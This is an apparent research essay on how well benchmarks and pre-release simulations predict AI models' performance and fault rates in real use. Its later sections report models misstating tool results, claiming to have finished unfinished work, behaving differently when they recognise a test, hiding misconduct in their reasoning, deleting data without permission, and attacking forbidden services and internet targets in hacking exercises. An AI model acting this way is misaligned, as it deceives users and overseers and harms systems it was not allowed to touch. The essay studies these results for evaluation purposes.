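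A small random sample of the missing tasks would give the evaluator more information than either method. The owner could pick 20 at random from the 50 tasks she kept for herself and, after doing them, run them through the model. If it got about 36% of them right, the estimate for all her tasks would be 0.5 × 84% + 0.5 × 36% = 60%, and the small sample would add a standard error of only about 5 points. She would lose little by taking part, since she wouldn't have to give up AI. This method assumes that she keeps an honest list of her tasks and that a model's answer is worth judging even when she no longer needs it.

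### Randomising tasks or people

METR's trials randomise which tasks people use AI on, so that AI use doesn't depend on how suitable a task is for AI. Usage records don't separate the two. But people have to submit their tasks before they are assigned and finish them afterwards, whichever way they are assigned. To get people to comply, METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay. The result would still be an average over the tasks in the trial, which doesn't show what people gain when they can decide where to use AI.

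To measure a model's effect, an evaluator can randomly give some people access to it and others none, let everyone choose their own tasks, and compare the results of all their work. The measured effect then includes the effect of good and bad task choices.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) reports a field experiment with entrepreneurs in Kenya. The experiment's results may have depended on which problems the entrepreneurs took to the AI. A test on a fixed set of business questions would not detect such an effect.

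Experiments of this kind need many participants, because people's results differ for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose business owners' profits have a standard deviation as large as their average. With 300 owners in each group, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 8% of average profit, so an experiment would probably miss a gain of 5%. Adjusting for each owner's earlier profits can reduce this noise. METR expects the same difficulty with developers, and adds that those who rely most on AI would be even less willing to join if they might have to do all their work without it.

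An evaluator comparing two models can avoid that last problem by assigning each person one of them. If people choose their own tasks and know which model they have, the comparison includes any change in the tasks they bring. The evaluator should then measure the value of all their work, not just the success rate in their conversations, because people with the better model may attempt more.

METR tried a version of this design with a fixed task in a November pilot, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program for training a model run faster. METR randomly assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. Participants all had AI and couldn't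 withhold tasks, so the pilot avoids two of the problems that spoiled the second trial. But METR picked the pilot's only task, and people using Fable 5 for their own work might have chosen different ones.

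## How much depends on how people ask and what they do with the answer?

Participants in METR's November pilot all had the same task, but each had to decide what to tell the model, what to ask next and when to trust the result. A benchmark fixes these decisions in advance by giving the model a complete question and scoring the answer.

A person's chance of ending up with the right answer is

m · a + (1 − m) · c,

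where m is the chance that the model answers her actual request correctly, a is the chance that she accepts a right answer, and c is the chance that she gets there anyway when the model doesn't. Her wording, the details she leaves out and her follow-up questions all affect m. A benchmark measures m for its own wording and assumes that a is 1 and c is 0.

Suppose a model gets 90% of complete questions right, but only 70% of the business owner's hurried ones. If she accepts 90% of its right answers and corrects 20% of its wrong ones, she ends up with the right answer 69% of the time (0.63 + 0.06). If she corrected 60% of its wrong answers, that would rise to 81%.

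### Benchmark questions put by people

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) measured how much this matters on 396 questions about mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The questions came from MMLU, one of the benchmarks behind Vafa and colleagues' survey. In the main experiment, 650 online workers answered some questions alone and others after chatting with an unnamed chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. They had to send the chatbot at least one message but could write what they liked. They earned $5 plus 10 cents for each right answer.

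The researchers also tested the models without people. When they made a model reply with a single letter, as many benchmarks do, its accuracy differed by an average of 21 percentage points from that of people using it. When they let it answer in its own words, the difference fell to 10 points, so about half of the discrepancy came from the answer format, not the people.

GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 points when each model answered freely on its own. People using GPT-4o beat people using Llama by only 9 points, or by 5 if they had first tried the question themselves. In mathematics, people with GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone. People with Llama did about as well as Llama alone, because they caught some of its more frequent mistakes.

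The worker copied the question almost exactly, got an answer and submitted it in only 34% of conversations. To see where errors came from, Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which the worker got a question wrong even though GPT-4o alone had answered it correctly in all 50 attempts. In 36% of these conversations, GPT-4o gave the right answer but the worker submitted a different one. In the other 64%, it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the worker had asked a related question or left out a necessary fact. GPT-4o itself classified the conversations, so these shares are approximate, but the way workers asked seems to have caused more of the errors than what they did with the answer.

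The workers had the complete question on the screen, but the owner has to work out what a model needs to know about a client, so she may leave out more than they did. However, she also knows the client and has more at stake than the workers' 10 cents.

### Describing symptoms

People also left out details in a medical trial, and the effects were much larger. Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) summarises the trial, in which Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK participants medical scenarios from a set of ten. One described a young man with a severe headache after a night out. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or their usual resources, such as a search engine.

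When the models received the scenarios directly, they identified the condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. The gap was much smaller when the task was to decide what to do, such as whether to call an ambulance. The models alone chose correctly 56.3% of the time, compared with less than 44.2% for people using them. A patient's safety depends more on this decision than on identifying the condition. Even if every user had described the case perfectly, the models would have chosen wrongly for many patients.

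The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* lists three causes. People didn't know what to tell the model, small changes in wording led to very different answers, and people struggled to separate good advice from bad when they got both. The researchers inspected only 30 conversations by hand, which is too few to show how much each cause contributed.

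A remark that a benchmark would leave out can also change the advice. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports a test of OpenAI's health chatbot, launched in January 2026. In borderline cases, the odds of a changed recommendation were about 12 times as high when the message mentioned family or friends who played down the symptoms, though the interval is wide (3.7 to 36.6). Most of the changes were towards less urgent care.

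When people leave details out of a request, supplying them later may not fix the problem. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), models averaged 90% when they received the whole instruction at the start and 65% when a simulated user revealed it over several messages. Models that made a mistake early tended not to recover. The result is over a year old, but it suggests that a model should find out what it needs before it answers.

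In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app who had real symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead the conversation, and the other four interviewed the user to get more information. The researchers compared the chatbots' suggested diagnoses with those that some participants later reported getting from a clinician. The four interviewing versions included the right diagnosis in their top five suggestions about 72% to 78% of the time, and their accuracy was on average about 28% higher than that of the user-led version.

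All five versions used the same model, so changing the instructions apparently lets a developer recover much of what users leave out. But Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list, not what participants concluded or did. In the formula, they raised m and didn't measure a or c. Only about 9% of participants reported a diagnosis, though those who did were similar to the rest in age, sex and type of illness.

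### Accepting the answer

The way a model presents an answer can matter as much as whether the answer is right. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave people questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. Different groups saw different support for the model's answers:

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Final accuracy |
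|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Predicted probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| A language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

With m fixed at 0.6, the formula reproduces the last column. People who saw the language model's explanations did better than the model, and the other groups did worse than if they had accepted every answer. The published statistics imply only about 20 people per group, so the exact figures are uncertain. In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations didn't help participants spot wrong answers. This may be because explanations help more with logic puzzles, where readers can check each step, than with facts they would have to look up.

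People who are worse at a task than the model will often overrule it when it is right. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. When the human was better than the AI, the two together outperformed the human alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the two together did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Most of the systems were much weaker than current ones. If the pattern still holds, benchmark scores will most overstate what people achieve with a model in fields where the model has become better than they are.

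### New prompts for a new model

People also change how they ask when they get a better model. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), Jahani, Manning and colleagues measured this with image generators in December 2023. They showed 1,893 people a target picture and asked them to reproduce it in at least ten attempts by writing prompts for either DALL-E 2 or the stronger DALL-E 3. The participants did not know which model they had. A program scored how similar each result was to the target, and the best fifth of participants earned an extra $8.

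People with DALL-E 3 wrote prompts that were 24% longer and scored 0.0164 higher on average, which is about a fifth of a standard deviation. To find out why, the researchers ran both groups' prompts through both models. Compared with DALL-E 2 prompts on DALL-E 2, the average scores changed as follows:

| Prompts written by users of | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 |
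| DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

Changing only the model accounted for 0.0084 of the gain, or 51%. Jahani and colleagues attribute the rest to the new prompts. A company that only replayed old prompts through DALL-E 3 would have missed about half the improvement.

However, the split depends on the order of the changes. If the prompts change first, they add only 0.0020, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the model then adds 0.0144, or 88% of the gain. So the model alone accounts for about half of the gain, the prompts alone account for at most a small part, and the rest comes from combining the two. The estimate of half is also imprecise, because the p-value of 0.024 for the prompts' contribution on DALL-E 3 implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.001 to 0.015, from almost none of the gain to nearly all of it.

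A third group used DALL-E 3 while GPT-4 silently rewrote their prompts, which was DALL-E 3's default setting. The rewriting removed 58% of the gain over DALL-E 2. GPT-4 often added details that weren't in the target picture. The result shows that rewriting is risky when the software has no information about the user's aim, though someone who just wanted an attractive picture might have welcomed the added details.

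### Do better models need less from the user?

ChatBench and the medical trial used models from 2024, and a stronger model may be better at interpreting vague requests, prompting users for missing details and explaining its answers. If so, the gap between benchmark scores and results with people should shrink as models improve.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) found the opposite for quality. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own professions, either without AI or with one of 13 models. Models trained with more computing power did better work on their own, but the people using them did not do better work. Having any model raised the average grade from 3.3 to 3.9 out of 7. Better models did save time, about 8% for each year of progress. Participants earned no more for a 7 than for a 5, which may have discouraged some from aiming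 higher, though the average grade was well below 5. They also used a plain chat window with few tools, unlike many people who use current models for work.

Evidence from 2026 models is more favourable to the reply. In METR's pilot, people worked much faster with the newer model, so they benefited from at least some of its improvement. But the pilot didn't compare people using a model with the model working alone, so it doesn't show whether the gap between the two has shrunk.

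Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested whether everyday wording still makes models' advice worse. They rewrote 60 exam-style medical cases as a patient might describe them, keeping every fact. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, gave advice of the right urgency 81.8% of the time on the exam versions and 78.7% on the patient versions. When the researchers kept the patient versions but asked for a one-letter answer, the figure rose to 84.4%, so part of the small drop may come from the difficulty of grading free text. In the emergency cases, many free-text answers made the advice depend on something the patient should check first, which can't be credited in a single-message test.

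Wording alone seems to have little effect on these models. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues had no human users and included all the facts, whereas people in the medical trial often left some out. No model can take account of a symptom that nobody mentions unless it asks. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) therefore proposes testing whether models ask key questions before anyone has put the patient's problem into a neat description.

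Repeating ChatBench with current models would test the reply directly. Those models would presumably answer nearly all its questions correctly on their own, so almost every remaining error would come from the conversation or from the user's decision.

### Replacing people with simulated users

Such trials are affordable but slow to repeat for every new model. Base pay for ChatBench's 650 workers came to $3,250 for two models, so each additional model would need about 325 more people and $1,600. Skilled participants cost more. Merali paid professionals $15 to $30 for a task of about 26 minutes. Even ChatBench's full set of 7,336 conversations has only about nine per question and model, so the standard error on a single question can reach 16 points.

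Many evaluators therefore have a language model play the user. They give it a goal, let it talk to the model under test and score the outcome. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on τ-bench, a set of 165 customer-service tasks such as changing a flight. The agent under test, GPT-5.2 in every case, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users.

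The simulated users were easier to deal with than people. When GPT-4o simulated the user, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. Simulated users also tended to give all the details at once and seldom complained. On an index of similarity to people from 0 to 100, the best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

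That index gives a sixth of its weight to success rates and most of the rest to style and behaviour, which an evaluator may not need to reproduce. On success rates alone, GPT-4o was off by an average of 9.6 points across levels of difficulty, while groups of people differed from each other by 8.1 points. A simulator that sounds nothing like a customer can therefore still give a useful estimate of how often an agent succeeds.

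Results for a different agent were less encouraging. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o's success rate as the agent on τ-bench's retail tasks ranged from 67% to 76% depending on which model played the customer. People then played the customer in 18 of the tasks. With Americans, the agent succeeded 31% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, and 39% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five. Some of the difference from the simulated runs is a selection effect, since tasks picked for five failures in a row will tend to go better on another try, but luck is unlikely to explain all of it.

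Training a simulator on real conversations is a natural remedy, but results so far are mixed. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained a small model, UserLM, to write the user's side of WildChat conversations. GPT-4o solved 74.6% of coding and mathematics problems when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suspect such drops occur because small simulators can't follow their instructions. In their tests, UserLM sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent, and overall it resembled people less than GPT-4o did.

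Chang and colleagues checked their simulator against real users on the same questions. They trained GPT-4o to simulate users with conversations about 237 questions and tested it on the other 159. Training raised the correlation between simulated and real success rates from 0.41 to 0.63 for conversations with GPT-4o, and from 0.39 to 0.65 for those with Llama. But Llama's accuracy with no user already correlated at 0.61 with the real success rates, so the simulated user added very little for that model.

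Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of the tasks. An evaluator can use the smaller set to correct the simulated score. Suppose an agent succeeds on 78% of 1,000 tasks with simulated users. On a random 100 of those tasks, it succeeds 76 times with simulated users and 62 times with people. The simulated score is 14 points too high on those 100 tasks, so the corrected estimate for all 1,000 is 78 − 14 = 64%.

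The correction removes the simulator's average bias, but it may not save many human trials. If simulated and real outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the best version of this method reduces the variance of the estimate by a fraction of about ρ². With ChatBench's correlation of 0.63, that is 40%, so 60 people would give about as precise an estimate as 100 would without the simulator. The saving would probably be smaller in practice, because that correlation is between averages over several people, not single conversations.

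The people in the smaller set also need to resemble the eventual users. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the agent succeeded 51% of the time with white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39% with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. The error from simulating customers was 12 points for the first group and 20 for the second, so a correction based on one group would give the wrong success rate for the other.

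## Can behaviour in deployment be forecast before release?

A company that is about to replace a model can test the new one using records of what real people asked the old one. In June 2026 OpenAI described a way to do this, called deployment simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested the method on the versions of GPT-5 that reason before they answer, to forecast how often a new model would misbehave in ChatGPT, for example by inventing web search results.

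### Replaying old conversations

The method has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of fault that nobody was tracking.
4. Count how often each known fault occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, count the same faults in the same way in the new model's real conversations, and compare.

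Let u(x, f) be the chance that model f commits a given fault on task x, where x now includes everything earlier in the conversation. If f₁ is the new model and f₂ the old one, the forecast estimates

Σₓ h(x|f₂) · u(x, f₁),

while the rate in real use will be

Σₓ h(x|f₁) · u(x, f₁).

The new model writes the replies in both cases, but the forecast uses the conversations people had with the old one. Even a perfect simulation will therefore be wrong by

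Σₓ (h(x|f₁) − h(x|f₂)) · u(x, f₁),

which is the effect of any change in what people ask. The same kind of sum decides whether a dominating model can fall behind in use, except that here it counts faults instead of successes.

The new model writes only one reply per conversation, so the forecast also leaves out how a user would respond to that reply. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

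The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four models between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Of the 20 faults tracked, eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as harassment, and nine were misconduct by the model, such as claiming to have finished a task when it hadn't. GPT-5 labelled the replies. The sample left out business accounts, customers' own software, Codex, conversations with attached files, and anyone who doesn't let OpenAI use their data, so the results apply mainly to personal chat.

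### How accurate were the forecasts?

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual "Challenging Prompts", a set of real requests that had led earlier models to misbehave. The set covers nine of the harmful-content faults. Over three releases, the real rate of one of these faults changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%).

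Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism. Every model passed every extremism prompt, so those results gave no forecast in either direction. On the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the prompts seven times. It is fair to count the three extremism misses, because a test that every model passes is not much use for forecasting, but they account for most of the gap between the two methods.

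The 92% also covers only faults whose rates changed a lot, and nobody knows before release which faults those will be. Across all 27 combinations of fault and release, the simulation got the direction of change right in 20 and the prompts in 16.

The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. On a log scale, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 across 60 combinations of fault and release. A high correlation is easy to get here, because some faults are over a hundred times as common as others and their order changes little from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and about 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's real rates.

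Five of the 20 faults show how much the forecasts for GPT-5.4 varied in quality (rates per 100,000 replies):

| Fault | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Stating facts its own reasoning contradicts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
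| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for tool results correctly predicted that the fault would become three times as common. The worst failure was the forecast for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted a steep fall, but the rate tripled and was 21 times as high as forecast.

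Before looking at GPT-5.4's real conversations, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that the simulation would predict its fault rates better than assuming they would match GPT-5.2's. The results did not support this (p = 0.66). The simulation was closer on 11 of 20 faults, but its average score was slightly worse, mostly because of large misses on two faults: stating facts that the model's own reasoning contradicts and, to a lesser extent, calculator hacking. Averaged on a log scale, the simulation's forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.75, compared with about 1.80 for GPT-5.2's rates.

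The simulation predicted the new rates more accurately than the old rates did for 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the other 9. Someone deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet know which rates will change, and has to infer that from the forecasts. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 implied that the rates of eight faults would change at least 1.5-fold from GPT-5.2's real rates. Five of those rates moved in the predicted direction and three moved the opposite way.

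For harassment, one of the three, the forecast of 36.5 looked like a large improvement on GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0. But when the researchers simulated GPT-5.2 itself, they got 37.6, so the apparent improvement was almost entirely simulator error. Comparing two simulations is therefore safer than comparing a simulation with real use, because errors that affect both models equally cancel out.

A second registered hypothesis was that the simulation would give better rates than the difficult prompts. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts in March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, and replaced them in April, after improving the simulator but before seeing the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected two errors in the figures used for comparison. The p-value was 0.13 for the March forecasts, 0.006 for the April ones and 0.047 after the corrections. They say the last p-value shouldn't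 count as confirmation. Only the March forecasts were made entirely before release, and those alone would be weak evidence.

The search for new faults has had only one known case to detect so far, calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found afterwards that their search would have detected it before release. They know of no other significant new misconduct in ChatGPT during the period. For GPT-5.4, a search of about 700,000 real conversations found nothing new. If the search detects any fault that appears at least ten times, it is unlikely to have missed a new one that occurs in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies.

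### How much did people's requests change?

A forecast can go wrong because the simulator differs from the real ChatGPT or because people bring different conversations to the new model. To separate these two causes, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use, then had it respond in the simulator to conversations from its own users.

Suppose a fault occurs 40 times per 100,000 replies in real use, 20 times when the simulator replays the new model's own conversations, and 25 times when it replays the old model's. The simulator alone halves the measured rate. Using the old model's conversations raises the estimate by a factor of 1.25, which hides some of the simulator's error, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 1.6.

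Most of the largest errors for GPT-5.4 came from the simulator. If the simulator had reproduced the real environment perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was a difference in how they ran the model, which they have since fixed.

This comparison of one model's behaviour on two sets of conversations is unusually direct evidence of how much h(x|f) matters in practice. When ChatGPT users moved from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, changes in what they asked shifted none of the 20 rates by more than about 2.5-fold. Replaying old conversations therefore seems a reasonable way to compare models that are only a few months apart.

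We can infer little from this result about δ, the share of the mix that changes between two models. People's tasks could have changed a lot, since half of all requests could switch from recipes to travel plans without affecting the rate of hateful content. A small change in tasks can also have a large effect. If nearly all instances of a fault come from one request in a thousand, and such requests become 2.5 times as common, the fault's rate rises about 2.5-fold even though only 0.15% of requests have changed.

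Some of the shift may also have been unrelated to the new model. The GPT-5.2 conversations ended in January 2026, and the GPT-5.4 conversations came from March 12 to 26. Williams and colleagues found that fault rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during those periods. They now think replaying only the most recent conversations would have been better.

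A forecast based on old conversations can fail when a new model is much more capable, because people may ask it for things they never asked of the old one. Suppose a new model can manage people's bank accounts, and such requests soon make up 10% of the total. If a fault occurs 20 times per 100,000 replies on the old kinds of request and 500 times per 100,000 on the new kind, the forecast will be 20 per 100,000 and the real rate 68. A larger sample of old conversations wouldn't help, since none of them contains a request to manage a bank account. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence about sudden changes in what a model can do.

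### Forecasts from public conversations

Researchers without access to OpenAI's private records can instead replay WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts of how the models would behave in deployment were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

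Using the previous model's real rates as the forecast might well be more accurate than the WildChat forecasts, but an outside auditor usually doesn't know those rates. An estimate that is typically within a factor of three is useful to someone who has no other estimate.

WildChat also comes closest in the study to testing a large jump in ability, because its users wrote for models several generations older. The moderate loss of accuracy suggests that people's changing habits have a limited effect on these faults in ordinary chat. But replaying old chats can't show what happens when people start to use abilities that GPT-4 lacked.

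Auditors judging misconduct also lack each model's private reasoning, which the labelling program had read but OpenAI doesn't publish. Without that reasoning, the average error on the misconduct faults rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, although the difference could be due to chance.

### Can models tell a test from real use?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user. Suppose a model misbehaves 0.5% of the time when it thinks it is in a test and 5% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises 99% of test cases, its measured rate of misbehaviour is about 0.55%. If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, it misbehaves in about 4.8% of them, almost nine times the measured rate. Adding more test cases of the same kind wouldn't reduce the error.

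Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable tests are by giving transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. The tests included the AIME mathematics exam, programming problems, and scenarios designed to tempt a model into deception.

| Source of the transcripts | Share classed as tests |
|---|---|
| Standard tests | 98.9% to 100% |
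| Real conversations | 5.4% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% |

The copy mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. The real conversations it misclassified as tests often came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. In the mathematics and programming tests, GPT-5.2's reasoning contained no mention that someone might be testing its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend). In the deception scenarios, such mentions appeared 26.8% of the time, compared with 0.018% in real conversations and 0.007% in simulated ones. So recognition is probably a small problem for tests of arithmetic but a serious one for tests of honesty, where a model might change its behaviour if it thought someone was watching.

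Newer models may recognise a test even when it replays real work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model in September, describes a simulation that used programming tasks from the company's staff. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original work. The original work came from several models, so the difference doesn't prove that Astra recognised the simulation, because Astra may mention tests more often than those models do.

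Apollo Research tested Astra in separate scenarios and found that the model showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

### Simulating agents

Replaying a chat is easy because the model only has to write text. An agent may also read files, run programs and send requests over a network, and those files and services have changed by the time an evaluator replays its work. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could also cause the damage the evaluator wants to forecast.

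Williams and colleagues therefore had another model write the responses that the agent's tools would have given. They tested this on about 120,000 programming tasks from OpenAI staff. A judge model compared real and simulated versions of the same work and tried to pick the real one. At first it mistook the simulated version for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulating model the original record of the work, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to online services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

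The researchers had adjusted the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, so other settings may be harder to imitate. In the Astra simulation, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the figure was 42.6%. That is fairly close to 50%, but it means a capable model can sometimes tell the difference.

### What system cards now report

OpenAI has begun to publish such forecasts in its system cards. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) forecast that, without safeguards outside the model, about 0.056% of replies would contain harassing content. OpenAI called the method experimental and warned that its estimates were sometimes significantly biased.

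Nobody has properly checked those forecasts. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI explains that it had since changed the simulator too much to compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly with real use. The fifth step holds a company accountable for its forecast, but the company can't carry it out if it changes how it measures faults between the forecast and the outcome. It could keep the old measuring program running until the check is done, even after building a better one.

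OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would hide its uncertainty about 10% less often than GPT-5.5 and misrepresent finished work about 30% less often. The 10% figure is doubtful, partly because the simulator's typical error was 1.5-fold, much larger than a 10% change. Comparing two simulations removes errors common to both models, but the simulator may not distort both equally. OpenAI also tested several faults at a level where one comparison in ten would look significant by chance, and did not correct for the number of tests.

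The forecast for OpenAI's programmers was more accurate. The simulation suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without permission. According to OpenAI, monitoring how staff actually used the model showed an increase of similar size.

Some of the conversations in that simulation came from staff who were already using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the forecast easier. A company might similarly reduce the problem of changing requests by giving a new model to a small group first and replaying their conversations along with the old ones. The group will start to use any new abilities, although requests from OpenAI's programmers are a poor guide to what a teacher or a business owner will ask for.

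OpenAI replayed 54,218 staff tasks with its new model Astra and with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra took seriously objectionable actions in 34 of them (0.063%) and Sol in 73 (0.135%), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. When OpenAI left out tasks in which either model showed awareness of being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. However, a model may suspect a test without writing it down. The labelling relies on the models' written reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling that reasoning and less likely to reveal misconduct in it.

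### Harms too rare to sample

The simulation works for faults that appear in an ordinary sample of conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) states that the company's experiments can't be expected to measure anything that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A fault at that limit would still occur about 5,000 times in a billion messages.

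Suppose a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations. A sample of a million has only about a 10% chance of containing one. If it contains none, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3 in a million, which could still mean up to about 3,000 failures in a billion conversations.

Deliberate misuse is even harder to forecast from old conversations. Someone who wants help with a weapon may try many wordings until one works, so their requests depend much more on the model's weak points than an ordinary user's do. Old records contain the wordings people tried on the old model. If the new model resists those but has a different weakness, replaying them will make it look safe, while attackers will keep searching until they find the new weakness. The records also exclude requests sent through customers' own software and requests from people who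 withhold their data, and some of these may come from serious attackers.

Evaluators therefore still need targeted tests, which deliberately put a model in situations where it might do serious harm. The Astra system card reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously objectionable actions in 0.135% of ordinary staff tasks. It also describes a targeted test in which OpenAI gave Sol extremely hard hacking exercises and planted a tempting shortcut, an internal service that Sol had no permission to attack. At its highest reasoning setting and without the usual safeguards, Sol mounted a substantial attack on that service 55.4% of the time. OpenAI built the test after the Hugging Face incident, in which similar exercises led its agents to break into the model-sharing platform.

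The 55.4% doesn't reflect ordinary use, because OpenAI picked the hardest exercises, and the 0.135% is almost no guide to how Sol behaves when it faces a nearly impossible task and a forbidden way to solve it.

Astra never attacked the planted service, but it did behave dangerously in another targeted test. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be switched on by accident. When the instructions didn't specify whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked targets on it in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions more explicitly put the internet off limits, Astra did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so these rates may overstate what it would do to real targets.

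### Sampling risky conversations more heavily

An evaluator can measure rare harms more efficiently by drawing extra conversations from the risky part of the records and then correcting for the oversampling. Williams and colleagues suggest using this method, called stratified sampling, in future versions of the simulation.

Suppose a program flags one conversation in 1,000 as being about dangerous chemicals, and the new model gives harmful help in 1% of those. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would then contain one harmful reply on average, and 37% of such samples would contain none.

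Now suppose the evaluator draws 50,000 flagged conversations and 50,000 unflagged ones. The flagged half yields about 500 harmful replies, or 1%. Since one conversation in 1,000 is flagged, the evaluator multiplies this by 0.001 and gets the right answer, 1 per 100,000, with a standard error of about 4% of that rate. The same kind of weighting can correct a success rate when people bring some tasks more often than others.

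The gain applies only to harms that the program flags. If the evaluator finds no harmful replies among the 50,000 unflagged conversations, the rate there could still be as high as 6 per 100,000. Unflagged conversations make up nearly all the traffic, so the overall rate could be as high as 7 per 100,000, even though the estimate for the flagged part is precise. An ordinary sample is therefore still better for discovering unanticipated dangers, though stratified sampling is good for measuring those already anticipated.

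### Extrapolating to rarer cases

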